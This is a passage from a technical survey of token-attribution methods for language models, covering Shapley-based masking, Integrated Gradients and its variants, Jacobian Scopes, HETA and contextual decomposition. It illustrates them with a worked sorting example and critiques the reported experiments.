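Methods that let the model write new answers face a further problem, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects the Shapley conditions.

Efficiency is the first property to fail. In the order A, B, C, A's credit is v(A) − v(none) and B's is v(A and B) − v(A), where v(A) is the score for A alone. The two v(A) terms cancel when the credits are added, but only if they are equal. If the software draws a new answer each time it needs v(A), the first answer might score −6 and the second −6.5. A then gets 6, B gets 4.5 and C gets 1, for a total of 11.5 instead of 11.

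Caching fixes this. The software draws one answer for each combination, stores its score and reuses that score wherever the combination appears. The terms cancel again, and all the Shapley conditions hold for the stored table. *MeClear* calls such a table of fixed noisy scores an empirical game.

But they hold only for that table. A second run would draw different answers and give different Shapley values, which would also add up exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is. Even a unit with no real effect would usually get a non-zero score, because the answers to the prompts with and without it are drawn separately.

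Naudot and colleagues also note that averaging several answers per combination steadies the scores but does not restore efficiency if the software draws new answers each time it evaluates a combination. Storing the averages would do both, but would take several times as much computation. Rescoring a fixed output avoids the problem because the output's probability after a given prompt involves no random draw.

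For long inputs, llmSHAP can use a sliding window, which computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time while keeping all the others present. It then averages each unit's scores over the windows that contain it. A window of one unit is equivalent to leave-one-out, and a window covering the whole prompt gives ordinary Shapley values. For ten units, the full computation takes 1,024 model calls with caching and 10,240 without it, while a window of three takes at most 64.

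The window breaks both efficiency and symmetry. Naudot and colleagues prove this with four units, a to d, and windows of two. The value is 1 for a and b together, 1 for b and c together, 2 for all four, and 0 for every other combination. Units a and c are indeed symmetric, because each adds the same amount to every selection from b and d. The paper's worked example, however, leaves out the units outside each window, which its own algorithm keeps:

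| Unit | Exact Shapley value | Paper's worked example | Paper's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| b | ⅔ | ½ | 1 |
| c | ½ | ¼ | ¾ |
| d | ⅓ | 0 | ½ |
| **Total** | **2** | **1¼** | **3¼** |

The conclusion holds either way, since neither version adds up to 2 or treats a and c alike. But the worked example suggests that windows give out too little credit, whereas the algorithm gives out too much in this case.

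Naudot and colleagues tested the variants by asking GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms, treating each symptom as a unit. They compared each variant with Shapley values computed from fresh answers every time. As the number of symptoms changed, the values computed with caching agreed with this reference most consistently, those from leave-one-out fluctuated most, and those from a window of three fell in between. From four to ten symptoms, the running time grew exponentially for full Shapley values, with or without caching, and roughly linearly for the window and leave-one-out.

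These timings come from two runs for each number of symptoms. The agreement measure, cosine similarity, doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so it can't detect a wrong total. In the sorting example, the leave-one-out scores of 8, 4 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the Shapley values, even though they add up to 13.

Noise can also make rankings unreliable. Wang and Jia retrained an image classifier with different random seeds and valued its training images each time. The rankings from Shapley values had an average correlation of only 0.04 between runs. They proved that Banzhaf values tolerate the most noise of any method in a broad class that includes Shapley values and leave-one-out. This is partly because Shapley values depend heavily on a few combinations. With 20 units, the score for unit i alone has a weight of 1/20 in i's Shapley value but about 1/524,000 in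 its Banzhaf value. Retraining a classifier is much noisier than asking a model the same question twice, so the problem may be milder for prompts.

### Scoring combinations as well as units

Another option is to report interactions separately instead of dividing them among units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores without showing that the two words are positive only as a pair.

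Earlier interaction methods tested every combination of input units up to a fixed size, which limited them to about 20 units. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which units to mask, then decodes the important combinations from the model's outputs.

Kang and colleagues used SPEX on a modified version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the largest contributions towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a joint effect between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

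SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX fits a set of them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. An analyst can then compute Shapley values from these interactions without more model calls.

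Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, which has no interaction terms. They also report that SHAP predicted these outputs worse than a constant guess. That test favours methods fitted to random masks, while Shapley values are meant to divide one total among the input features.

Both methods fail if many combinations matter, and neither paper tested them on programs. Even 2,000 calls per explanation is a lot for a large model, and a reader still has to interpret what may be hundreds of interactions.

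## Integrating gradients along a path

Removal-based methods use only a model's outputs on incomplete prompts, so a good estimate can take thousands of model calls. An analyst who has the model's weights can also compute gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the target score changes when one number in the input changes slightly. One backward pass gives this rate for every number in every token's embedding. Commercial interfaces generally don't return gradients, so the methods in this section suit open-weight models and models that a developer runs in-house.

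### The plain gradient and saturation

In the sorting example, a unit is either present or absent. To take a gradient, we let A, B and C take any value from 0 to 1 and assume that the same formula, v = −12 + 6A + 2B + C + 2AB, still gives the score. The slopes are

∂v/∂A = 6 + 2B  ∂v/∂B = 2 + 2A  ∂v/∂C = 1

With the full instruction, all three units equal 1 and the slopes are 8, 4 and 1. These slopes equal the leave-one-out scores because the formula is linear in each unit when the other two stay fixed, which is rarely true of real networks.

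A token's embedding contains many numbers, often thousands, and each has its own slope. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its slope. Adding up a token's products gives a signed score, which estimates how much the target score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slopes stayed constant. Some researchers instead use the norm of the products (the square root of the sum of their squares), which is never negative. If a token's products are 3 and −3, for example, their sum is 0 but their norm is about 4.2.

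The slopes usually don't stay constant. Suppose that x is the strength of the phrase "in descending order", from 0 to 1, and that the model gives the token `reverse` the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 12x))

As x goes from 0 to 1, the probability rises from 0.007 to 0.999 and the log-probability rises by 5.01. But the slope of the log-probability is 12 × (1 − p), which is only 0.01 at x = 1. Gradient times input therefore attributes only 0.01 to the phrase, although the phrase accounts for the whole rise of 5.01. The function has saturated, meaning it is now so flat that small changes to the input barely affect it.

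Explaining the logit instead of the log-probability would help here, because the logit still rises at a rate of 12. It would not help when a layer inside the network saturates.

### The Integrated Gradients formula

Integrated Gradients measures the slope at every point between a baseline x′ and the real input x. For input number i and target score f, the formula is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

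As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its real value. The integral is the average slope along that line. In the saturated example, a baseline of x = 0 gives the phrase its full 5.01 points, because integrating a rate of change gives the total change.

For the sorting instruction with a baseline of zero, A, B and C all equal α along the path. The slopes are 6 + 2α, 2 + 2α and 1. Their averages are 7, 3 and 1, which add up to 11.

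Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by a list of axioms, including these:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different target scores, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients can break this rule when a function saturates.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however their internal calculations differ.
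- **Linearity:** the same condition as for Shapley values.

Software can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up slopes at a limited number of points. For a language model, the procedure is:

1. Choose the target score, the eligible tokens and a baseline embedding for each.
2. For step k of n, move every eligible embedding a fraction k/n of the way from its baseline to its real value.
3. Feed these embeddings directly into the first layer, since no text corresponds to them, and compute the target score.
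4. Run a backward pass to get the slopes.
5. After the last step, average the slopes and multiply each average by the distance its number has moved.
6. Add up the results for each token.
7. Compare the total with the real change in the target score.

Taking the slope at the end of each step, as in this procedure, gives these scores for the sorting instruction:

| Steps | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
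| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| 20 | 7.05 | 3.05 | 1 | 11.1 |
| limit | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |

With n steps, the total is 11 + 2/n, so the error halves when n doubles. Using the slope at the middle of each step would give exactly 7, 3 and 1 with a single step, because the slopes here change at a constant rate. The error is larger in the saturated example, where 20 end-of-step slopes give 4.71 instead of 5.01.

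### Why the scores match Shapley values here

The scores 7, 3 and 1 are also the Shapley values. If each unit arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, every order of arrival is equally likely. When A arrives at time α, B is already there with probability α. A adds eight points if B is there and six if not, which averages 6 + 2α. This is also the slope for A at the point α on the path, so averaging over arrival times gives the same result as averaging along the path.

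The argument works for any multilinear function, meaning one in which no unit is multiplied by itself. A neural network need not be multilinear between "absent" and "present". Replacing the term 2AB in the formula with 2A²B leaves the eight values in the table unchanged, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so the Shapley values also stay the same. But the slopes along the path become 6 + 4α² for A and 2 + 2α² for B, and Integrated Gradients gives 7.33, 2.67 and 1.

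Both sets of scores add up to 11. They differ because Integrated Gradients also depends on how the model responds to half-strength instructions, which no user can type.

### Paths that pass through real words

With a baseline of zeros, each embedding halfway along the path has half its real values. This halved embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so the model is responding to input unlike anything in its training. Most proposed remedies come from work on BERT and related models, which are trained to fill in masked words.

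Discretized Integrated Gradients (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path whose intermediate points lie at or near the embeddings of real words. Sanyal and Ren required each embedding coordinate to either only increase or only decrease along the path, so that a sum of gradients would approximate the integral. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that a more general form of the integral does not need this restriction. Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients (2024) also follows a curved path that stays close to real words, and was tested on sentiment classification and question answering.

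Enguehard points out that Integrated Gradients moves all the words at once, so an intermediate sentence may mean something quite different from the original, even if each point on the path is a real word. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves each word in turn from a mask token to its real embedding while keeping all the others at their real values. In the sorting example, B stays at 1 while A moves, so the slope for A is always 8. The scores are 8, 4 and 1 before a final step that rescales them.

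These scores match the leave-one-out scores, and not only in this example. By Enguehard's formula, a word's contributions, summed over its embedding, equal the target score for the full sentence minus the score with that word masked. Two forward passes would give the same number without gradients. The integral divides each word's effect among the numbers in its embedding, but the method then adds these shares back together. It also has the weaknesses of leave-one-out, such as giving no credit to either of two mentions of the same fact.

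Enguehard tested Sequential Integrated Gradients on three models and three sets of film reviews, masking the 20% of words with the highest scores and measuring how far the model's predicted probability fell. The method caused the largest fall in seven of the nine combinations, and ordinary Integrated Gradients did so in the other two. The test favours Sequential Integrated Gradients because its scores are themselves the effects of masking words. Enguehard did not compare it with leave-one-out, which would have needed much less compute.

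The sequential version is slow because each word needs its own path. With sentences of about 25 words, ten steps per word take as long as 250 steps of the ordinary method. When both methods were given the same time, the sequential version still did slightly better on BERT, with a fall of 0.373 against 0.352. Explaining 2,000 longer reviews took about five days on one GPU. Enguehard suggests that the method would also work for autoregressive models such as GPT-2 but did not test it on them.

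### Zeros, padding or a mask token

Each score is relative to the baseline. A token whose embedding equals the baseline always gets a score of zero, because the difference x − x′ is zero. A baseline close to the embedding of a meaningful word is also a problem.

Suppose the padding embedding lies halfway to "in descending order", so the path for the sorting instruction starts at B = ½ instead of 0. The starting score is then −11, which leaves only ten points to distribute. B's slope still averages 3, but B moves only half the distance and gets 1.5. A gets 7.5, because more of B is present throughout the path, and C still gets 1. These attributions satisfy completeness, but a reader can't tell from them that the baseline already contained part of the instruction.

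Enguehard argues that padding carries this risk because models don't learn a meaning for it. The mask token is safer in BERT-type models, which see it in place of all kinds of words during training. The choice had a large effect in the film-review tests. This table shows how far the predicted probability fell on one dataset, SST2, with each baseline. Higher numbers are better:

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
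|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Discretized Integrated Gradients beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in all nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was the padding token, but lost in all nine when it was the mask token. Switching to the mask token therefore improved ordinary Integrated Gradients more than using a path through real words did, at least on these models.

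GPT-type models usually have no mask token. Enguehard recommends padding instead, while the experiments on autoregressive models by Nguyen and by Liu and colleagues, described below, use zeros. Madsen and colleagues argue against both zeros and random tokens, because the model's response to an input unlike its training data reflects extrapolation rather than the role of the missing word. They would restrict attribution to changes the model has been trained to handle. Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition because it was trained with a mask.

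A trained mask helps at only one end of the path, because the model has still never seen an embedding halfway between the mask and "descending". Madsen and colleagues avoid the path by defining a token's score as the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces the token. They also object to gradients in general, because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change and people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. They work for Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B, so the argument also favours their own product.

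### Mixture-of-experts models and missing points

Completeness depends on the target score changing smoothly along the path. Mixture-of-experts models violate this condition because the router, which picks the sub-networks (experts) for each token, can suddenly switch experts as the input moves along the path.

Suppose a score rises steadily by two points along the path and jumps by another three when the router switches, for a total change of five points. The gradient reflects the steady rise but not the jump, so the attribution scores add up to only two. The missing share, called the residual, is 60%, and taking more steps does not remove it.

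Nguyen measured the residual on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions. When the router chose experts afresh at every point on the path, the median residual was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. (A residual above 100% means the error was larger than the change itself.) Nguyen then made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, but let their weights in the result vary. The median then fell as steps were added, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Fixing the experts reduced the residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 at 200.

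A bug is an unlikely explanation, since the same code gave almost perfect totals on a linear model. Smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, showed the same general pattern.

Fixing the experts also means that the scores apply to a network that always uses the same set of experts, and they leave out any influence a token had through the router's choice of experts. An analyst who fixes the routing should report it along with the baseline and the number of steps.

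Steerling-8B has no such switching along the path, and its residual mostly shrank as Nguyen added steps. One version still had a residual of 13% after 2,048 steps. The two models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but these figures show that 20 or 50 steps can be far too few, even for a model without experts.

Scores that fail to add up can still rank tokens usefully. Nguyen tested the OLMoE rankings by deleting tokens in order of their scores, and by starting from a disrupted input and restoring them in that order. The rankings beat random ones for 91% of the explained tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random order is a weak test, though, and a developer who wants to say that a phrase accounts for a third of the score change also needs completeness.

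### Jacobian Scopes: a return to the gradient at the real input

Liu and colleagues, who published Jacobian Scopes in January 2026, think that integration makes attribution worse for language models. Their method uses only the gradient at the real input, but lets the analyst choose what the gradient explains. It works on the final hidden state y, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. The score for token t is

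Influence_t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

J_t, the Jacobian, is the table of slopes linking each number in the token's embedding to each number in y. The direction v specifies which change in y is of interest, and the bars stand for length. The result is the largest change in that direction that a small nudge of fixed size to the token's embedding could cause. A single backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. There are three choices of v:

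- **Semantic Scope** uses the direction that raises the target token's logit, so its score is the length of the ordinary logit gradient.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself. A longer y multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole distribution of next tokens.

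Fisher Scope needs some extra mathematics. The usual measure of how far one distribution differs from another, the KL divergence, is zero at the unchanged input and can't be negative. The real input is therefore its lowest point, where every slope is zero. The first useful information is in the curvature, which for changes in y has an exact formula:

F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

W is the matrix that turns y into logits, p is the list of next-token probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. Fisher Scope uses the main direction of F, which on average accounts for only about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity. Using 256 directions barely improved the results and took 256 times as many backward passes.

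Liu and colleagues tested six models with one to four billion parameters on two tasks. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a story passage, and IWSLT2017 consists of German talks with English translations. They replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores by zeros and measured the average fall in the correct token's log-probability. Here are three of the twelve settings, where higher numbers are better:

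| Model and task | Random | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in ten settings. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better on Gemma-3 4B translations. Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, since neither uses the identity of the correct token, on which the test is based. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

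They argue against Integrated Gradients by examining the gradients along its path. In one example, where Llama-3.2 predicts the word "liberal", the plain gradient highlights "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients gives much of the credit to the first few tokens. Near the baseline, where the input is almost blank, the gradient is very large and concentrated on the opening positions, which tend to absorb attention whatever they contain. Gradients from this part of the path therefore dominate the average. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often get the highest scores. Integrated Gradients also took about 20 times as much computation as the plain gradient, because it used 20 points on the path.

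This is good evidence against starting the path from zeros, but weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients in general. Liu and colleagues scored each token by the norm of its vector of contributions, not by their sum. This removes the signs, so a token whose contributions cancel, as in the example of 3 and −3, can still rank high. They also tried only one baseline and one number of steps.

The wins are also small, between 0.03 and 0.16 points of log-probability. Each compares the best of three Scopes with the best of two older methods. Liu and colleagues picked the best methods on the same data they used for the comparison, which gives the Scopes a slight advantage because there are more of them. Semantic Scope explains the same logit as gradient times input, and each beat the other in six settings. The gains therefore seem to come from explaining the whole distribution or its sharpness,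 rather than from the Jacobian itself.

The results also depended on how Liu and colleagues removed tokens. With padding tokens instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all twelve settings, but on the smaller Gemma model the gradient-based methods became almost indistinguishable. All three Scopes give only positive scores, so they can't show that a phrase made the output less likely.

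### HETA: adding curvature

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) keep the gradient's local view but add curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. They argue that plain gradients and Integrated Gradients miss influence in flat regions. In their example, the output is x₁ + x₂ − 2 when that is positive and zero otherwise. On a path from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), the output and its slopes are zero throughout, so both inputs receive zero attribution.

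The example is weaker than it looks. Integrated Gradients attributes the difference in output between the two ends of the path, and the output is the same at both ends, so zero is the correct answer. Raising x₁ to 2.1 would change the output, but 2.1 is a different input. Curvature wouldn't reveal that change either, since it is also zero in the flat region.

HETA combines three quantities for each earlier token i and the next token T:

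score_i = M_i × (β × S_i + γ × I_i)

M_i is the token's share of the attention flowing to the position of T, adjusted for the size of the values it carries. S_i measures curvature. I_i is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with token i present and with it masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5. Because M_i multiplies the rest of the score, a token that attracts little attention scores low even if masking it changes the prediction a lot.

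The curvature comes from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. In the sorting formula, the slope for A is 6 + 2B, so it rises by 2 for each unit of B and does not depend on A. The only non-zero entries in the Hessian are the 2s linking A and B. A curvature score that added up each row would give 2 to A, 2 to B and 0 to C, which would correctly show that A and B interact.

Pramanik and colleagues define the curvature score this way in their theoretical appendix, but their main formula and algorithm keep only the part of the Hessian that links a token's embedding to itself. In the sorting example, the score is then zero for all three units, so it misses the interaction that the method is meant to capture. The masking term can still capture some of the effect, as leave-one-out does.

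In the experiments, HETA beat every other method on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the test. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on LongRA, a dataset that puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo":

| Test (higher is better) | HETA | ReAGent | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
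| Soft-NC | 10.3 | 1.68 | 1.87 |
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Insertion | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Soft-NC perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how much the predictions shift. HETA scored about six times as high as ReAGent on Soft-NC, but only slightly higher on the two standard tests. Another method, GiLOT, came even closer to HETA on the standard tests, scoring 0.59 for deletion and 0.49 for insertion.

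Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 texts, each with an irrelevant story excerpt followed by a science passage that answers a question. To score each method, they scaled its total attribution to one, then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant words. HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score can't exceed 1. But the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10, so the real calculation must differ from the published definition, which makes the result hard to interpret.

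The experiments also suggest that curvature is the least important of the three parts. In a test of how well the scores matched the words that supported the answer, removing the Hessian reduced HETA's result from 0.81 to 0.72, while removing the masking term reduced it to 0.69 and removing the attention term reduced it to 0.64. The attention term seems to help overall, despite the risk of hiding important tokens.

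Computing curvature is also slow. For 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on GPT-J, Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for the full method and 240 seconds when squared gradients replace the Hessian. These times look too short, because masking each token in turn takes one run per token. For this many prompts, that would take over an hour on an A100 GPU at its theoretical top speed, even if caching halved the work. The reported times are plausible only if most of the prompts were much shorter than 512 tokens.

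## Splitting activations into relevant and irrelevant parts: contextual decomposition

To score a whole phrase with a gradient method, an analyst usually adds up the scores of its tokens. Murdoch and colleagues' contextual decomposition scores the phrase directly. It also leaves the prompt intact, so the model never processes broken code or an embedding halfway between two words.

The analyst first chooses a phrase, which can be a single token. The method then writes every activation h (each number that the network computes on the way to its output) as a sum of two parts:

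h = β + γ

The relevant part, β, comes from the phrase alone. The irrelevant part, γ, covers everything else, including any joint effect of the phrase and other words. At the input, the embeddings of the phrase's tokens go entirely into β and all other embeddings go into γ. A set of rules then carries both parts through each layer so that they always add up to the real activation. Multiplying the final β by the output weights gives the phrase's contribution to a logit.

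Contextual decomposition needs only one forward pass per phrase. For a language model, that pass gives the phrase's score for every vocabulary token at every later position.

### The three rules

A linear layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a bias b, a constant that the network learned in training. The multiplication is easy to split, because Wh = Wβ + Wγ. The bias belongs to neither part, so Murdoch and colleagues keep it separate, as a third part ζ, until the next operation. A 2019 extension called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) instead divides the bias in proportion to the size of the two parts:

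β′ = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If Wβ is 3, Wγ is 1 and b is 2, the relevant part gets three quarters of the bias and becomes 4.5. The irrelevant part becomes 1.5.

LSTMs also multiply activations by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes through. If each factor has three parts, their product has nine terms. The relevant part keeps only three of them:

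β′ = β₁β₂ + β₁ζ₂ + ζ₁β₂

Every term that involves other words goes to the irrelevant part, and so does the product of the two biases.

The last rule covers activation functions such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For an activation function σ, the method averages the change that β causes when γ is present and when it is absent:

β′ = ½ [σ(β + γ + ζ) − σ(γ + ζ)] + ½ [σ(β + ζ) − σ(ζ)]

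This is a Shapley value with two players, β and γ, and with the bias always present.

### The sorting example

The formula for the sorting instruction can also take the form of a product:

v = (2 + 2A) × (3 + B) + C − 18

Multiplying this out gives −12 + 6A + 2B + C + 2AB, as before. Suppose that the network computes the score in this way, with 2 and 3 as the biases inside the product. With the full instruction, A supplies 2 to the first factor and B supplies 1 to the second. The product rule gives:

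| Phrase | Relevant part | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 | 10 |

The two points from the interaction between A and B are included in the pair's joint score but not in either separate score. Subtracting the separate scores from the joint score therefore gives the interaction, 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. Murdoch and colleagues use the same subtraction to measure negation in phrases such as "isn't a bad film".

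This works only if the interaction arises in a product. Suppose an activation function outputs 6 for A alone, 2 for B alone and 10 for both. The activation rule scores A as ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7 and B as ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3. The pair still scores 10, so the subtraction gives zero even though A and B interact. The two networks have the same output for every combination of units but different scores. Contextual decomposition therefore lacks implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients.

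Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on film reviews in which a long passage had the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive passages from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, ahead of gradient times input (0.61), leave-one-out (0.58) and Integrated Gradients (0.33). Human readers labeled the passages, so the test measures how well the scores match human judgment.

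### What the method found in a language model

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, applied contextual decomposition to an LSTM that predicts the next word. They thought the original product rule discards too much. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" determines the form of the verb, but the words in between control the gates and so affect when the network uses that information. The original rule assigns the products of these two contributions to the irrelevant part.

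Their generalised version lets the analyst choose which terms count as relevant. Their main setting also counts terms as relevant when the phrase supplies the content and other words supply the gate, but not the reverse. In the sorting example, if A supplies the content and B the gate, A's score rises to 8 while B's stays at 2. The pair still scores 10, so the subtraction no longer reveals the interaction.

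A different setting gives credit only to the network's internal biases, and another leaves them out. Jumelet and colleagues used these settings to study how the network chooses between singular and plural verbs. The table shows how often the correct verb form got the higher score:

| Subject, then the noun before the verb | Full model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
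| singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The biases alone nearly always favour the singular, so the singular is the network's default. Predicting a plural verb requires evidence from the subject. Word frequency doesn't explain the default, because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms in the training text.

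If a coding model writes a certain line by default, the line has no source in the prompt, so low scores for every prompt token may be correct.

The split between biases and words depends on where the activation rule places the bias in the ordering. The table uses a version of the rule that averages over all orderings. Murdoch and colleagues' rule always puts the bias first, which lowers the two singular figures in the last column from 72.7% and 60.5% to 14.8% and 14.3%. The singular default appears under both rules.

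Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for pronouns. They compared the scores of "he" and "she" as the next word after sentence openings such as "The father likes the woman, because". "He" scored higher in 1.2% of sentences when both people were unambiguously female, but in 84.6% when both had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse.

The decomposition traced the preference to the output layer's bias. In the sentences with two unambiguously female people, the subject's contribution favoured "he" 77.2% of the time when the bias was added and 0.8% of the time without it. The subject was therefore strong evidence for "she", but the bias, 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", often outweighed it. Here the default was also the more common word, as "he" appeared nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text.

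### The scores still depend on context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that the relevant part depends on the surrounding words as well as the phrase, because the activation rule contains γ. For example, with tanh, no bias and a relevant input of 1, the same phrase has a relevant output of 0.76 if the surrounding words give a γ of 0, 0.48 if γ is 1 and 0.38 if γ is 3.

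If the score for "not" depends on the word "interesting" next to it, subtracting the scores for "not" and "interesting" from the score for "not interesting" doesn't cleanly isolate what the combination adds. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) makes a related point, calling the decomposition an approximation partly because of how it divides credit between a phrase and the phrase's interactions. ACD removes γ from the activation rule by using σ(β), but its rule for dividing the bias still depends on γ.

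Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average over many contexts. A language model replaces up to ten words around the phrase, 20 times in their experiments, and the network runs on each new sentence. The activation rule becomes

β′ = average of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)] over the sampled sentences

They call this Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD). A simpler method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), also samples the words around the phrase, but then replaces the phrase with padding and measures the drop in the output. The replacement methods described earlier instead sample replacements for the phrase itself.

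They compared the scores with people's sentiment ratings of phrases from film reviews. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| SCD | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Sampling helps a lot on BERT. On the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone does almost as well and needs no decomposition. The test also favours scores that ignore context, because each phrase has the same rating in every sentence. A programmer who wants to know what a phrase did in a particular prompt may want a score that reflects the context.

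### Splitting attention in a transformer

Transformers also have linear layers and activation functions, but their attention needs its own rules. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query by the keys of all the positions it can attend to, turns the results into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the values.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, extended the method to this step and called the result CD-T. They split the queries, keys and values with ACD's rule for linear layers, then compute the relevant part of each later quantity from relevant parts only:

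β_score = β_key · β_query / √d

β_weight = softmax(β_score)

β_output = Σ β_weight × β_value

Here d is the length of the key, and the sum covers all the positions in use. At every stage, the irrelevant part is the real quantity minus the relevant part.

In an invented example, a first-layer attention head processes the two-word input "descending order" and computes its output at "order". Every query, key and value is a single number, and there are no biases. The query at "order" is 2. The keys are 1 for "descending" and 0 for "order", and the values are 5 and 1. The attention scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 0 = 0, so softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The output is 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.52.

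Now let "descending" be the phrase. The query comes from "order", so its relevant part is 0. Both relevant scores are therefore 0, and softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. Only "descending" has a relevant value, so the relevant output is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The remaining 2.02 of the output is irrelevant.

If "order" is the phrase, its query is relevant but its key is 0, so the relevant weights are again 0.5 each and the relevant output is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both words together get the full 4.52, which is 1.52 more than the sum of their separate scores. The difference reflects the match between the query of one word and the key of the other.

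The relevant weight of 0.5 for "descending" does not depend on how strongly the head attends to that word. If the key for "descending" were −1, the word's real weight would drop to 0.12, but its relevant weight would still be 0.5. With 1,000 tokens in the input, the relevant weight would be 0.001 even if the head attended almost entirely to that word. These equations could therefore give misleading scores to single tokens in long prompts, at least in the first layer.

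### Finding circuits, including one for Python docstrings

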